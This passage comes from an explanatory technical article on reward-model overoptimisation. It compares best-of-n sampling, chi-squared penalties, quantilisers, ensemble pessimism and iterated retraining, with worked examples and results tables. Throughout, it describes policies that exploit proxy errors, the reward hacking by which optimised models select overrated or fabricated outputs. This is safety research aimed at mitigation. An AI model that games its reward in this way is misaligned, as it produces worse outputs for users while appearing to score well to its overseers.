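As n grows, the first term falls because the draws are more likely to include good responses, and the second rises because they are also more likely to include overrated ones. With the best n, the gap is proportional to ε₂^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better in general. The best possible method achieves a gap proportional to ε₂. If ε₂ is 0.001, the two gaps are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

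Best-of-n comes close to the best possible rate when the comparison policy's largest density ratio is close to its average one. A policy that spreads its probability over all correct answers in the same proportions as the reference policy meets this condition. Best-of-n can fail badly when the comparison policy makes a few outputs far more likely and changes the others little.

Their alternative draws from a policy with density ratio

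w(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − h)/c),

where c sets the strength of the penalty and h is the threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the exact solution for maximising proxy value minus c/2 times the chi-squared divergence. The weight rises linearly with the score, whereas under the exponential tilt it rises exponentially. To sample from this policy, the method draws a batch of responses, uses it to estimate h, and then accepts each response with a probability proportional to its weight.

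With a suitable c, this method achieves the best possible rate, and its guarantee does not weaken as the number of draws grows. The number of draws determines how accurately the method samples, and c separately limits how far the policy can move, whereas in best-of-n, n controls both. But the best c depends on the coverage and the proxy's error, which developers usually don't know. This method also fails if c is too small. In the worked example, its best true value is about 0.93, but when c is below 0.0001 it returns only worthless responses.

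Huang and colleagues tested the method on maths and multiple-choice problems, using four reward models. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over Phi-3-Mini, a small language model that served as the reference policy, with up to 8,192 draws:

| Reward model and task | Best-of-n | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B), GSM8K | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2B), GSM8K | 4.1 | 5.6 |
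| Llama-RM (3B), GSM8K | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| Armo-RM (7B), GSM8K | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| Armo-RM (7B), MATH | 21.7 | 26.7 |

GSM8K contains elementary school maths problems, and MATH contains harder ones. The method prevented harm with the weakest reward model, but many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the method, because the researchers tuned c but fixed n at 8,192. Huang and colleagues suggest that the differences are small because every answer is either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n does nearly as well as possible in that case.

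In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n under different assumptions. They measure performance by *win rate*, the probability that a response is truly better than one drawn from the reference policy, with ties counting as half. They measure the proxy's error by how often it ranks two responses from the reference policy in the wrong order. They argue that these measures are better suited to reward models, because reward models are trained on comparisons and best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

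If the proxy misorders a share p of pairs, the win-rate gap is at most a constant times

n × p × log(1/p) + E_M, with M = n/log(1/p).

E_M is the probability that the comparison policy would lose if its density ratio were capped at M. For example, a policy that always gives an answer to which the reference policy assigns probability one in 10,000 loses 99% of its probability under a cap of 100. Sriraman and Block prove that no method using the same samples and scores can beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n by more than a logarithmic factor, so best-of-n is nearly optimal in that case, though it still fails if n is too large.

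The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues' hardest cases involve rare outputs that have a large effect on the expected reward but hardly affect the win rate. If the worthless responses in the worked example were worth −1,000 instead of 0, best-of-31 would still have a win rate of about 94%, and the proxy would still misorder 0.2% of pairs, but the expected true reward would fall from 0.94 to about −30. Win rate is a sensible standard for ordinary chat responses, where the worst answer is merely unhelpful. Expected reward is the better standard when a few outputs could be far worse than the rest, because a high win rate is then little evidence of safety.

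Sriraman and Block also propose a fix for large n: drawing N responses and choosing at random from the top N/M. This approximates a quantiliser with q = 1/M, more closely as N grows. In the worked example, M = 22 gives a true value of about 0.956 however many more responses the system draws. Sriraman and Block prove that Huang and colleagues' chi-squared method can do far worse than this on win rate.

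### Subtracting uncertainty

The methods so far penalise unusual outputs whether or not the proxy is wrong about them. *Pessimism* instead lowers an output's score by an estimate of how wrong the proxy might be. Suppose b(y) is at least as large as the error on every output, in either direction, and the system maximises the average of r̂ − b. Then

V(π_opt) ≥ E_opt[r̂ − b] ≥ E_best[r̂ − b] ≥ V(π_best) − 2 × E_best[b].

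The first step holds because r̂ − b never overrates an output, and the second because π_opt maximises r̂ − b. The third holds because the proxy underrates π_best by at most the average of b. The gap therefore depends only on the uncertainty about a good policy, and even great uncertainty about bad policies causes no loss. Huang and colleagues regard the chi-squared penalty as an indirect form of pessimism, because a proxy trained on the reference policy's outputs is most likely to be wrong about outputs that policy rarely produces.

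The hard part is finding b. A common approach is to train an *ensemble* of several reward models, then either subtract a multiple of the standard deviation of their scores from their average or use the lowest score. This corrects an error only if some of the models don't make it. If five models all give the worthless responses in the worked example a score of 1.1, both methods still score them 1.1. If only one does and the other four score them 0, the average is 0.22 and the minimum is 0, so best-of-n almost never picks them.

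Suppose each of five models overrates 0.1% of responses, and all five share a tenth of those errors. Scoring each response by the lowest of the five scores removes the errors they don't all share, so only 0.01% of responses are still overrated. By the earlier formulas, the true value then peaks at about 0.98 after 100 draws, instead of 0.94 after 31, and harm begins at about 6,900 draws instead of 693. The ensemble delays the failure, but strong optimisation still selects responses that all five models overrate.

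Averaging models has a similar limit. If half the variance of each model's error comes from an error they all share, averaging five models cuts the standard deviation of the error by 23%, and averaging more models cannot cut it by more than 29%.

Ensembles therefore help less when their models share more errors, and several results suggest that they share many. The reward models that failed in Gui and colleagues' tests all failed on the same programming problems, and Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong checkers made nearly the same mix of mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Huang and colleagues, report in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

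Models trained on different data or built from different base models are likely to share fewer errors than models that differ only in their random seeds. But if all the human labels favour confident-sounding answers, every model trained on them may learn the same preference.

### Retraining on the optimised policy's outputs

New labels can correct errors that all the models share, unless the labellers make the same errors. In iterated retraining, the developer optimises against the proxy for a while, has people judge the resulting outputs, retrains the reward model on those judgements, and then resumes optimising.

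In each round, the developer measures and reduces the error under the latest policy, which then becomes the reference policy. Suppose good outputs are so rare that reaching them takes a density ratio of 1,000. If the average error is 0.001, reaching them in one step can cause an overestimate of up to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. If the developer instead takes three steps with a density ratio of at most 10 each, and retraining brings the average error back to 0.001 before each step, the final overestimate is at most 10 × 0.001 = 0.01.

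This works only if retraining reduces the error under each new policy. The labels must be accurate and numerous enough to include the important flaws, and the reward model must learn from them without becoming less accurate elsewhere. A flaw too rare to appear in one round's labels can become common in the next round. The optimised policy may also do damage before anyone labels its outputs, so it is safer to collect the labels before deployment.

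The most direct recent evidence is Dandapanthula and colleagues' 2026 experiment on clinical notes, where one round of corrections based on the optimised policy's outputs kept severe fabrications rare. However, a language model supplied the labels, and their simulation with four overrated outputs suggests that one round may not be enough.

Zhang and colleagues' refined rubrics delayed overoptimisation but did not prevent it. This result is only indirect evidence about retraining, because they refined the rubrics using responses from other, stronger models, not from the policy being trained.

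### Comparing the methods

Most of these methods require someone to choose how strongly to optimise. Laidlaw and colleagues reported results for each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, and Huang and colleagues also reported results for their method at its best setting. A developer without access to the true reward would probably choose a worse setting, so it helps if a method works across a wide range of settings. Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared and occupancy penalties performed well over a wider range than penalties on actions.

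| Method | What it limits | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | Density ratio, to 1/q | The reference policy is acceptable and the average error is small | Excellent but rare outputs stay rare |
| Best-of-n | Density ratio, to n | n is well chosen | n draws per response, and failure if n is too large |
| KL penalty | Average log density ratio | Large errors are not concentrated on rare outputs | Little computation, but weak protection against rare errors |
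| Early stopping | How far optimisation goes | Someone can tell when the true reward has peaked | Expert labels, and any gains still to come |
| Chi-squared penalty | Average squared density ratio | The proxy correlates with the true reward, and the penalty is strong enough | A discriminator or extra sampling, and less freedom to find new behaviour |
| Pessimism with an ensemble | Overrating on which the models disagree | The models share few errors | Several reward models, and lower scores for good but unfamiliar outputs |
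| Iterated retraining | Error under the latest policy | The labels are accurate and the corrections generalise | New labels in every round, and possible harm before each correction |
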